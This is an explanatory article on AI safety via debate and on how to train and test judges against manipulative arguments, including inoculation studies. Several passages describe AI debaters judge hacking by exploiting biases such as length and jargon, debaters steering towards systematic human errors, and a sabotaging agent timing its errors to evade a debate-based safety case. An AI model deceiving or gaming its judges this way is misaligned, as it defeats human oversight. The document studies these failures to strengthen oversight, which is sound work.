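# Training debate judges to resist manipulative arguments

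## What does a debate judge do, and why train one?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge only has to tell which side made the better case, not work out the answer alone.

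*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate to fill a gap in existing training methods. People can train an AI system on some tasks by demonstrating them, for instance by labelling pictures. When they cannot demonstrate a task, such as making a robot do a backflip, they can often still rate the result. On harder tasks they cannot even do that, because the subject is too unfamiliar or the flaw too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the exchange continues until it reaches a point that a person can check.

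### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

The verdict is the training signal. After each debate, training makes the winning statements more likely in future, much as programs learn the board game Go by playing against copies of themselves. No part of this process measures truth directly, so the system learns to give whatever answers judges reward, true or not. After training, developers can skip the debate and ask the system only for its opening answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also expected a model that predicts people's verdicts to replace them in most debates. This would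 apply the judges' habits, good and bad, to many more debates than they had read.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday and judges a debate between two answers, Alaska and Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side expects to change the judge's mind again. It follows a single line of argument and does not cover every consideration. If both debaters are strong, their failure to find a better line is evidence that the lines they left out were no better.

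The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to expose only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, two debaters trying only to win will both look for the most convincing way to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as one to settle by experiment for each kind of question and judge.

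They also gave a mathematical argument that debate could help a limited judge settle hard questions. They replaced the person with a program *H* that checks simple statements quickly and never errs. On its own, *H* can settle only easy questions. If one debater may supply supporting evidence *x*, *H* can settle any question *q* whose answer has a short, checkable proof, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent may respond with *y*, the question becomes whether some claim *x* survives every possible reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Further rounds extend this alternation of ∃ and ∀. When the number of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

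Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge then has to do. Suppose a debater misstates how many primes lie below some enormous number. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent points to the wrong half, and the halving continues until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The result depends on the judge getting that last step right, and people are less dependable than *H*. Irving and colleagues worried, for example, about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

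In their one formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won for 88.9 per cent of images. The classifier's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, where the dishonest side had found weaknesses in this particular judge.

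Researchers have since used debate to train language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. When no critic challenged its solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that earned reward by arguing against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. A trained model that wins reward by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right is said to be judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen by default unless the rules restrict the players.

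### Consultancy as the comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with a condition that has no opponent. They usually use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be true or false. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and assigned the adviser the true answer half the time. They intended it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use of AI, since a user typically reviews one model's answer.

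In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, many of them competitive debaters, argued and judged hard questions about science-fiction stories. Debaters could read the story, while judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer, though the gap disappeared when the language model GPT-4 did the arguing. About half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the adviser kept the relevant evidence out of view, which a more skilled adviser would do better. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or straight after a change of mind, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. Training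 might plausibly correct this habit.

Human judges did less well in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). AI debaters argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments in front of people, about half of whom began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no gain. More than four in ten judges still chose the false answer after reading a debate, and the debaters were arguing for assigned claims rather than choosing whichever falsehood would be most persuasive.

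A win over consultancy can also overstate what debate achieves. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, but considered consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider open consultancy, where the adviser picks which answer to defend, a cleaner comparison. Open consultancy is still risky, because judges in the 2024 experiments found such an adviser equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one.

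### Thresholds and superjudges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. Strong judges can follow arguments they could not have devised and will drop a bias once a debater exposes it, so honest debaters can help them judge far better than they would alone. Judges who welcome anything that supports their existing beliefs teach debaters to supply it. The best strategy against such judges may be to win with convincing but wrong arguments, in which case debate leaves them worse off.

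If this picture is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell presented this as an intuition and named two ways it could mislead. The range of ability between failure and success might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Results from AI judges suggest that a judge's accuracy without debate is a poor guide to whether debate will help it. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, two models were each right about 85 per cent of the time before reading a debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 rose to 90 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79, although the fall was not statistically significant.

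A threshold would make it worth a good deal to improve the judges. Irving and Askell took their model from forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, kept doing so for years, and improved with practice. They hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. The measures they proposed for making people better at judging were:

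- peer review
- practice
- debiasing, meaning exercises that aim to reduce known errors of judgement
- formal training such as argument mapping, in which people draw out how an argument's premises support its conclusion
- expert panels
- tournaments

They left open which of these works best, but required that the skill carry over to subjects the judge has never practised on. Highly capable AI debaters will raise questions and arguments that no training course anticipated.

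### What makes an argument manipulative

A manipulative argument persuades the judge through features unrelated to whether its conclusion is true. Suppose two debaters argue over why a village reservoir lost water one summer. The cause was a leak, but the dishonest debater argues that it was drought. Both debaters have the same records and quote them accurately. Rainfall was a fifth below normal, and the water level fell as fast in the wet weeks as in the dry ones. The honest debater writes three sentences, pointing out that rain would have slowed a loss caused by drought and that this loss never slowed. The dishonest debater writes a full page that opens with the rainfall figure, returns to it four times, uses "evapotranspirative deficit" where "evaporation" would do, and dismisses the wet weeks as one observation against a comprehensive hydrological picture. The judge chooses drought and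 explains that this side seemed to know more.

Nothing on that page explains the wet weeks. The dishonest debater won through length, repetition and technical vocabulary, and could have used them just as well to argue for the leak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that real verdicts shift towards whichever side uses such devices.

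A debater can use vivid or emotional language without being manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) separates manipulation, which takes advantage of biases and mental shortcuts, from rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, and notes that a choice can take emotion into account and still be rational. If the records mention water seeping through the dam above the village, the honest debater may describe it in frightening detail, because the seepage is evidence of a leak. But a moving account of a farmer who lost her crop has no bearing on the answer, because she lost it whether the cause was drought or a leak.

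Some definitions instead count any influence that bypasses conscious reasoning as manipulation, which is too broad. People accept testimony from a credible source more or less automatically, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes, and few would call that manipulation. Likewise, a debate judge does nothing wrong by taking a verified quotation at face value.

Defining manipulation by relevance to truth covers both sides, so an honest debater who pads a correct case with jargon is also arguing manipulatively. The definition also shows why the opponent's reply may not be enough protection. Debate catches false statements because the opponent has an incentive to refute them, but the page about drought may not contain any. The opponent can still point out the padding and jargon, though the judge has to see why they should not count.

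### Training the judge

Researchers have tried three main kinds of training that might help judges resist manipulative arguments. Inoculation, also known as prebunking, warns people of a coming persuasion attempt and shows them a weakened, refuted example of it. Lessons in argument evaluation teach people to recognise fallacies, weigh evidence and trace how a conclusion follows from its premises. In feedback training, people judge cases and then see the right answers. Few studies have trained debate judges in any of these ways. Most of the evidence comes from research on misinformation, deception detection, forecasting and persuasion by AI systems, and it may not carry over to debate, where an opponent answers every argument.

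The value of such training to debate depends on which errors it removes. Average error is how often a judge is wrong over a fixed set or mix of arguments. Worst-case error is how often the judge is wrong against the most effective misleading arguments that an attacker can find, where an attacker is any person or model that chooses arguments to mislead. The two can differ widely because trained debaters may steer towards exactly the questions that people get wrong, a problem that Irving (2025) describes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A judge who errs on two questions in every hundred looks reliable on an ordinary mix, but is wrong every time against a debater who has learned to steer each debate to those two. Training that removed one of the two errors would halve the judge's average error, but the debater would still win by using the other.

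The attacker may also change in response to the training. A debater that learns from verdicts is an adaptive attacker, unlike a fixed set of test arguments written beforehand. If judges learn to discount jargon, jargon stops earning reward, and the debater switches to whatever still earns it. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experiments to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If a study picked its debaters at random, honesty might win only because the liars lacked practice. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most often before measuring the judge. They accepted that even then there might be a better lie that nobody had found.

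## How can we tell whether training lowers worst-case error or only average error?

If judges make fewer mistakes on a test after taking a course on misleading arguments, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the course lowered worst-case error or only average error. They need a different kind of experiment to distinguish the two.

### Two definitions

Let *a* be a case that a dishonest debater could make, and let *e*(*a*) be the probability that the judge picks the false answer after reading *a* and the honest debater's best reply. To define average error, researchers must also choose a distribution *D* of such cases, for instance a set of transcripts written before the study began. To define worst-case error, they need the set *A* of all cases the dishonest debater could make.

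average error = E[*e*(*a*)], with *a* sampled from *D*

worst-case error = max *e*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*

A rare argument hardly affects average error, but it determines worst-case error if it is the most effective one. The set *A* also grows with the attacker's ability, so worst-case error can rise even if the judge doesn't change.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished worst-case error from average error for image classifiers. They also defined an intermediate quantity, adversarial risk, which is the error on the worst input near each example, averaged over examples. The counterpart in debate would be the judge's error when facing the dishonest debater's best argument on each question, averaged over questions.

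Researchers usually can't compute worst-case error, because they would have to search every possible input. Instead, they run one attacker and count its successes, which gives only a lower bound, since a better attacker may exist. The true worst-case error can be much higher. When Uesato and colleagues tried stronger attacks on five published defences, accuracy under attack fell below 10 per cent for four of them, including one that fell to zero from 75 per cent in its original evaluation. Likewise, a trained judge who withstands an attacker may be hard to mislead, or the attacker may be weak.

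A dishonest debater trained to win will move towards the arguments with the highest *e*(*a*). Irving and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment with handwritten digits. They played nine games on each image, one for every false label, and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if any lie succeeded. The players had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest side's high win rate therefore shows how the judge performed under close to the strongest attack the game allowed.

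Experiments with people cannot search as thoroughly, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends training the debaters before measuring the judges. Even practised debaters may dislike lying and so argue badly when they have to, which would make the judges look better than they are.

### How the average can fall while the maximum stays put

Suppose dishonest debaters have three tactics: padding, jargon and the false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others. The invented figures below show the percentage of debates in which each tactic leads the judge to the wrong answer, before training and after two different courses.

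| | Untrained | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Jargon | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| False dilemma | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Average over an equal mix | 28 | 21 | 23 |
| Maximum | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Course A teaches judges to discount padding and jargon but does not cover false dilemmas. It cuts errors by about a quarter on a test that mixes the tactics equally. But a debater who had learned that false dilemmas work best was already using them before the course, and wins just as often after it. Course B improves the test score less but cuts that debater's win rate from 40 to 25 per cent. A study that reported only the average would lead readers to choose course A. Course A would have looked even better if the test had contained more padding, although the judges would have been no different.

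### What search does to a small error rate

Even a low error rate across every tactic may give little protection if the attacker can choose among many arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater drafts *n* arguments, and each independently has a probability *p* of fooling the judge. The chance that at least one of them would work is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2 per cent, an attacker who writes 100 drafts has an 87 per cent chance of success. Training that halves *p* to 1 per cent lowers that chance to 63 per cent, but the attacker can get back to 87 per cent by writing 200 drafts, and can exceed 99 per cent with 500. When *p* is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *p* times the number of drafts, *n*, so an attacker can cancel out a halved error rate by writing twice as many drafts, which an AI debater can do very easily.

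The independence assumption matters a lot. If the 2 per cent comes from a few gullible judges who would accept any of the drafts, while all the others would reject every one, an attacker with a hundred drafts succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the same as with one. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, because drafts on the same question tend to share weaknesses.

The attacker must also predict the judge, who reads only the argument that the attacker finally submits. An attacker who picks a draft blindly still has a 2 per cent chance of fooling the judge. Prediction is possible only when the judge's errors follow a pattern. An attacker can learn to exploit a judge who reliably trusts precise-sounding statistics, but not one who sometimes misreads a sentence through tiredness. Debaters in training can learn such patterns from the many verdicts they see, and they could also try out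 drafts on a model that imitates the judge.

Some arguments are much more dangerous than others, so a small test may miss the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models, where a failure that a small test misses may appear among millions of requests. If request *i* produces the failure with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). They estimated these probabilities for a small set of requests and found that the largest one grows predictably with the size of the set. By extending the trend in the ten highest values, they could forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900. In tests of dangerous misuse, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

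Researchers could try something similar with debate judges by showing each argument to many people and extrapolating from the most misleading ones. This would be expensive because estimating a probability near 1 per cent takes hundreds of readers per argument. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt. Neither condition holds when a debater invents a new tactic.

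### What a finite test can rule out

Suppose trained judges read 300 randomly selected arguments and get every verdict right. At 95 per cent confidence, their true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which is the value of *π* that solves (1 − *π*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect.

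A judge with a perfect score on 300 arguments could therefore still have the 1 per cent error rate in the search example, at which an attacker choosing from 100 drafts succeeds 63 per cent of the time. To limit that attacker's success rate to 5 per cent, the judge's error rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 5,800 verdicts without a mistake.

The bound applies only to arguments selected in the same way as those in the test. If that method yields a false dilemma once in a thousand arguments, a test of 300 will probably contain none, but a trained debater may use one every time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for AI models that fail only when a hidden trigger is present. If testers can expect to encounter the trigger only a few times in total, however many tests they run, they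 cannot reliably estimate the risk in use from the model's outputs alone. A related limit applies even if testers choose each query based on earlier answers.

That result covers the hardest case, in which the trigger is built so that failed attempts reveal little about where it lies. Human errors are probably easier to find, since a judge who is slightly swayed by a little jargon may be persuaded by more of it. When there are clues to where errors lie, deliberate search is far more efficient than random testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compared the two methods on simulated driving and humanoid locomotion. To find rare failures, adversarial search needed 198 times fewer samples than random testing on one task and 3,100 times fewer on the other. A study of judge training can search in a similar way by paying people, or training models, to find arguments that still mislead the trained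 judges.

### Arguments, tactics and judges

"Worst case" can refer to a single argument, a tactic or a group of judges. The worst argument is the transcript that misleads the largest share of judges. The worst tactic has the highest error rate averaged over many arguments that use it, so an attacker who identifies it knows what kind of argument to write. The worst group is the judges who err most often when all judges read the same material.

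If judges have a 40 per cent error rate on false dilemmas, these arguments might fool every judge two times in five, or they might always fool two judges in five and never the others. More training on false dilemmas makes sense in both cases, but in the second it might be easier to identify the susceptible judges and not let them decide debates.

Finding any of these maxima takes more data than finding an average. Liu and colleagues inserted four kinds of manipulation into debates about detective stories and showed the debates to 369 people. Across all four, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant, so the study could not establish which tactic was worst. The evidence on individual transcripts was even weaker, because the plan assigned only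 five readers to each of the 64 manipulated dialogues. If every dialogue had the same true error rate of 40 per cent, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one would fool all five of its readers and look like the worst argument in the study purely by luck. Since each person judged only one debate, the results also could not separate susceptible judges from unlucky ones.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by using one group of judges to find the most misleading arguments and a new group to measure how misleading they are. Irving and colleagues faced a similar problem in the digit experiment. Counting only the liar's best result from nine noisy games exaggerated the liar's strength, so they averaged three runs for each lie.

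### An experiment that would separate the cases

A suitable experiment would cross two kinds of judge, trained and untrained, with two kinds of opposition, a fixed set of arguments and an adaptive attacker. If course A from the earlier example worked exactly as described, the error rates in the four cells would be:

| | Fixed arguments | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 28 | 40 |
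| Trained judges | 21 | 40 |

The benefit appears in the left column but not the right, so the training has lowered only average error. After course B, the bottom row would be 23 and 25.

The comparison is fair only if the attackers get equal practice against both groups. If attackers practise on untrained judges and then face trained ones, the experiment shows only whether old tricks still work, which the fixed arguments already test. One team of attackers should therefore practise on trained judges and another on untrained judges, with the same number of attempts, and each team should then face new judges from the group it practised on. The untrained judges should also spend as long on an unrelated exercise as the trained judges spend in training, so that extra time and attention can't explain a difference between the groups.

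The study by Liu and colleagues is a useful starting point for the materials, but it falls short of this design in two ways. First, they used six language models to screen the manipulated dialogues, and kept a dialogue if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away. This selected for arguments that influence AI judges, which may not be the ones that most influence people. Second, they left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a manipulation, so no debater could object to it. This helps isolate the effect of the manipulation, but in a real debate the opponent could point out the jargon or name the fallacy. The adaptive half of the experiment should allow such replies.

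To measure transfer, the course should leave out entire tactics that later appear in the test. New examples of a familiar tactic would test only whether judges can recognise what they have already studied.

Researchers also need to check how training affects honest debaters. Liu and colleagues applied each manipulation to the true side as often as to the false one, and a training study should do the same. Judges who learn to rule against anyone who uses jargon will do better when the liar uses it and worse when the honest side does. Some debates should contain no manipulation, so that researchers can see whether training has made judges suspicious of sound arguments. Psychologists have measures from signal detection theory that separate sharper judgement from general suspicion.

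A second test some weeks later would show whether the gains last. Some judges should take only the delayed test, because an immediate test also gives judges practice.

To have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent, such an experiment would need about 360 verdicts in each cell, each from a different judge. That makes more than 1,400 judges in all, nearly four times as many as Liu and colleagues analysed, not counting any delayed test. Showing that training helps less against adaptive attackers than against fixed arguments would take even more judges.

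Evidence that training failed would be easier to interpret than evidence that it worked. If attackers still fool trained judges 40 per cent of the time, worst-case error is at least 40 per cent, whatever happened to the average. If they succeed only 25 per cent of the time, worst-case error could still be higher, because stronger attackers might do better. Researchers could give the attackers two, four and eight times as much practice and see whether their success rate keeps rising. It would be encouraging if the rate levelled off, although an untried tactic could still fool the judges more often.

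### Strategic errors in the debate safety case

How low worst-case error needs to be depends on what a dishonest debater could do with the errors that remain. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, addressed this while setting out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that carries out research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. The argument has four parts:

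- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- Good play produces wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, *ε*.
- The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

The judges matter most to the second part. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about such mistakes. But the results might not apply to questions whose answers nobody can check, and researchers do not know how low systematic error must be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

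Whether a judge's errors give a debater reason to lie depends on how they are spread across questions. A debater that can choose which answer to defend gains from lying only where its best lie would win more than half the time. Suppose a false dilemma has a 40 per cent chance of fooling one judge on every question, while it always fools a second judge on 40 per cent of questions and never on the rest. Both judges have the same overall error rate for that tactic. Honesty is still the better strategy with the first judge, but with the second the debater will learn to lie on the questions where the tactic always works. A study of judge training should therefore also report error question by question.

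A system intent on causing harm could save its wrong answers for when they would do the most damage. In a 2025 post on its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute explained that standard learning theory treats the fraction *ε* of failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur. Since nobody can tell in advance which errors the judges will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome.

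Buhl and colleagues then rely on the setting to limit the damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the developer resets its datacentre, and *ε* is 0.2 per cent. The agent can expect to get away with about two bad actions, at whichever points it chooses, which is too few if sabotage takes 20. The argument fails if one action can do the damage, or if the agent can accumulate errors by coordinating across resets. They therefore limit their case to low-stakes settings, where a few errors cannot cause a disaster, and do not think that current techniques support a strong version of it even there.

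In such a setting, judge training only has to reduce the share of questions on which the best available lie beats the best honest reply, among the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. It does not have to eliminate every successful lie. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that developers can observe those questions directly from the debaters' behaviour. Developers could therefore test trained judges on a sample of them, at least where experts with more time can establish the right answer.

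## How does inoculation against persuasion work, and how long does it last?

Inoculation theory began as an explanation of why people give up beliefs they have never had to defend. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, argued that people mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding opposing arguments. This leaves them confident but unprepared, like someone raised without exposure to germs who has no resistance to infection. If so, a weakened dose of the opposing case should protect a belief better than more arguments in its favour.

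### McGuire's experiments

To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that almost nobody questioned. He chose four pieces of health advice, such as brushing your teeth after every meal and seeing a doctor once a year. He told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. The students read messages of about 600 words, underlined the main point of each paragraph, and later rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

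A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief, such as that yearly check-ups catch illness early. A refutational defence raised two objections, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and answered them in detail. The attack was a message that argued against the belief, either by developing the objections the student had already seen answered or by raising two new ones. Each student received a different combination of messages on each topic.

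Agreement averaged 12.44 when students had read neither a defence nor an attack, and 9.94 when they had read only an attack. The table shows average agreement when a defence came first.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the objections it had covered and none against new ones. Supporting arguments alone did little, but adding them to the refutation protected students against new objections too. McGuire argued that the refutation showed students their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to take the supporting arguments seriously. Students who received both also read twice as much about the topic, which may account for some of the benefit.

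Students with only the refutational defence did no better against new objections than students with no defence. An attacker who knew which objections these students had studied would choose new ones. If the attacks were an equal mix of old and new objections, these students' average agreement would be 11.06, not far below the 11.38 of students who had read both defences. Most of the difference between the two courses disappears in the average, as in the invented example of courses A and B.

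The supportive defence also raised agreement the most before any attack, to 13.48, but gave the least protection afterwards. A course that makes judges more confident may therefore do little to help them resist misleading arguments.

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's original inoculation experiment, this time with 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those given supportive arguments and 2.22 among those given no defence. Because the inoculated students had started slightly lower, they were only 0.6 points above the untreated group after the attack. The benefit over no treatment was clear for a belief about investing in education but not for one about antibiotics. The original attacks had reused objections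 that the defence refuted, so this replication probably provides little evidence about resistance to new ones.

### From the warning to the reader's own arguments

An inoculation treatment starts by warning people that someone may attack their belief and that they may not be ready to defend it. Researchers call this warning "threat." A trainer can state it openly or demonstrate it with an unexpected objection.

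The trainer then presents a weakened argument, which has to be strong enough to be worth answering but too weak to change the reader's mind. The right strength is difficult to judge. In the experiment by Fransen and colleagues, inoculated students agreed with the beliefs slightly less than students given supportive arguments, even before the attack.

The refutation follows immediately and shows what is wrong with the argument. Readers should then begin thinking of their own objections and answers, which psychologists call counterarguing. This step matters most for a debate judge because it could prepare them for arguments the trainer never thought of. It is also the hardest to observe, and much of the evidence for it is indirect.

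### Defending a claim or recognising a technique

McGuire's treatments defended particular beliefs, but many newer ones teach people to recognise a technique, such as frightening language or a false dilemma, whatever the topic. Fransen and colleagues consider this a different process from defending a belief. Rehearsing the case for vaccination gives a person a stronger belief to fall back on, whereas someone who has only learned to spot scaremongering may recognise it in a message about vaccines and still be influenced.

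A debate judge would need the second kind. The trainer would have to know the right answer to defend a judge's belief about the question under debate, and then there would be little need for a debate. Protecting the judge's first impression could also do harm. In the study by Carro and colleagues, about half the judges began with a mistaken view, and the purpose of the debate was to change it. McGuire counted it a success when a belief survived, but a good judge has to give up a false belief as readily as keep a true one.

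Inoculation against techniques seems to be weaker than inoculation against specific content. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, cite a meta-analysis that found this difference, and suggest that specific facts are easier to remember and attacks on them easier to recognise.

### Games, videos and chatbots

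Treatments also differ in how much people have to do. In passive forms, people read or watch a refutation, while in active forms they produce some of the material themselves by writing, playing a game or holding a conversation. There is only weak evidence that active forms work better, though they might be expected to encourage more counterarguing. McGuire and Papageorgis tried both reading and writing, and according to Fransen and colleagues the average results were the same.

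The best-known active form is *Bad News*, an online game developed by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. Players spread misinformation on a simulated social network, using humorous examples whose flaws are easy to see. They practise six techniques, including polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning. Maertens and colleagues asked 674 people to rate the reliability of misleading posts. Straight after the game, players' ratings were 0.78 standard deviations lower than a control group's, a large effect. The ratings measure how far people believe the posts, not whether they can name the technique, and they would also fall if players had become more suspicious of everything.

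Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others have also made short videos that each explain one technique. In a 2022 field study, they ran some of them as YouTube advertisements and quizzed viewers within a day. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers were about 5 to 10 per cent better than a control group at recognising the technique.

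The 2026 study tested a 19-second video that reached 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Later, a poll showed users another invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the video, 60 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 per cent. As a measure of behaviour, the researchers also recorded clicks on a link to learn more. Users clicked it on 0.31 per cent of showings to the treated group and 0.11 per cent of showings to the control group.

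These results are less impressive than the number of users suggests. The first poll had only 806 answers. The researchers chose the control group by birth month, but counted people as treated only if they had watched at least half the video, which about 12 per cent did. People who choose to watch an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. Both groups also scored higher after five months than at first, which suggests that the results depended partly on who chose to answer. Because the poll asked about a single manipulative headline, it could not show whether viewers would wrongly call an honest headline manipulative.

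Chatbots can adapt inoculation to each person. Szabó, Yang and colleagues built one on OpenAI's GPT-4o model (*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, 2026). It first argues for a misconception, for example that brushing every day damages tooth enamel. When the user disagrees, it asks for reasons and evidence and suggests how to look for them. The aim is for users to build the refutation themselves.

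The experiment's analysis included 61 people, each of whom took four lessons on different topics. In one they talked to the chatbot, in another they wrote refutations of listed misconceptions, in a third they read an essay supporting the true claim, and in the fourth they had no treatment. After each lesson they read a persuasive essay against the true claim and rated their certainty that the claim was true on McGuire's 15-point scale. The opposing essay reduced certainty by 0.50 points after the chatbot, 1.62 after writing, 1.80 after reading and 2.18 after no treatment.

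The difference between the chatbot and no treatment was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the overall test across the four conditions was not significant, and there was no clear benefit from any treatment in a model that allowed for differences between people and topics. The ranking also changes if the fall in certainty is measured from before the lesson instead of just before the attack. On that measure, certainty fell by 0.54 points with the reading lesson and 1.35 with the chatbot. The chatbot is therefore promising but unproven. The attack came immediately after the lesson and repeated the same misconceptions, so the experiment also could not show whether protection lasts or extends to new arguments.

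### How fast protection fades

Maertens and colleagues studied how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. The first tested inoculation against a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people cause global warming. Participants who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 per cent. Those who had just read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent, so the message seems to have persuaded them as well as protected them.

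Other participants saw the petition about 8 or 29 days after the message. The researchers used similar delays for *Bad News* and for a video about emotional language. The table gives the difference between treated and control groups in standard deviations.

| Treatment | What it measured | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Belief about scientific agreement | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
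| Game | Perceived reliability of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

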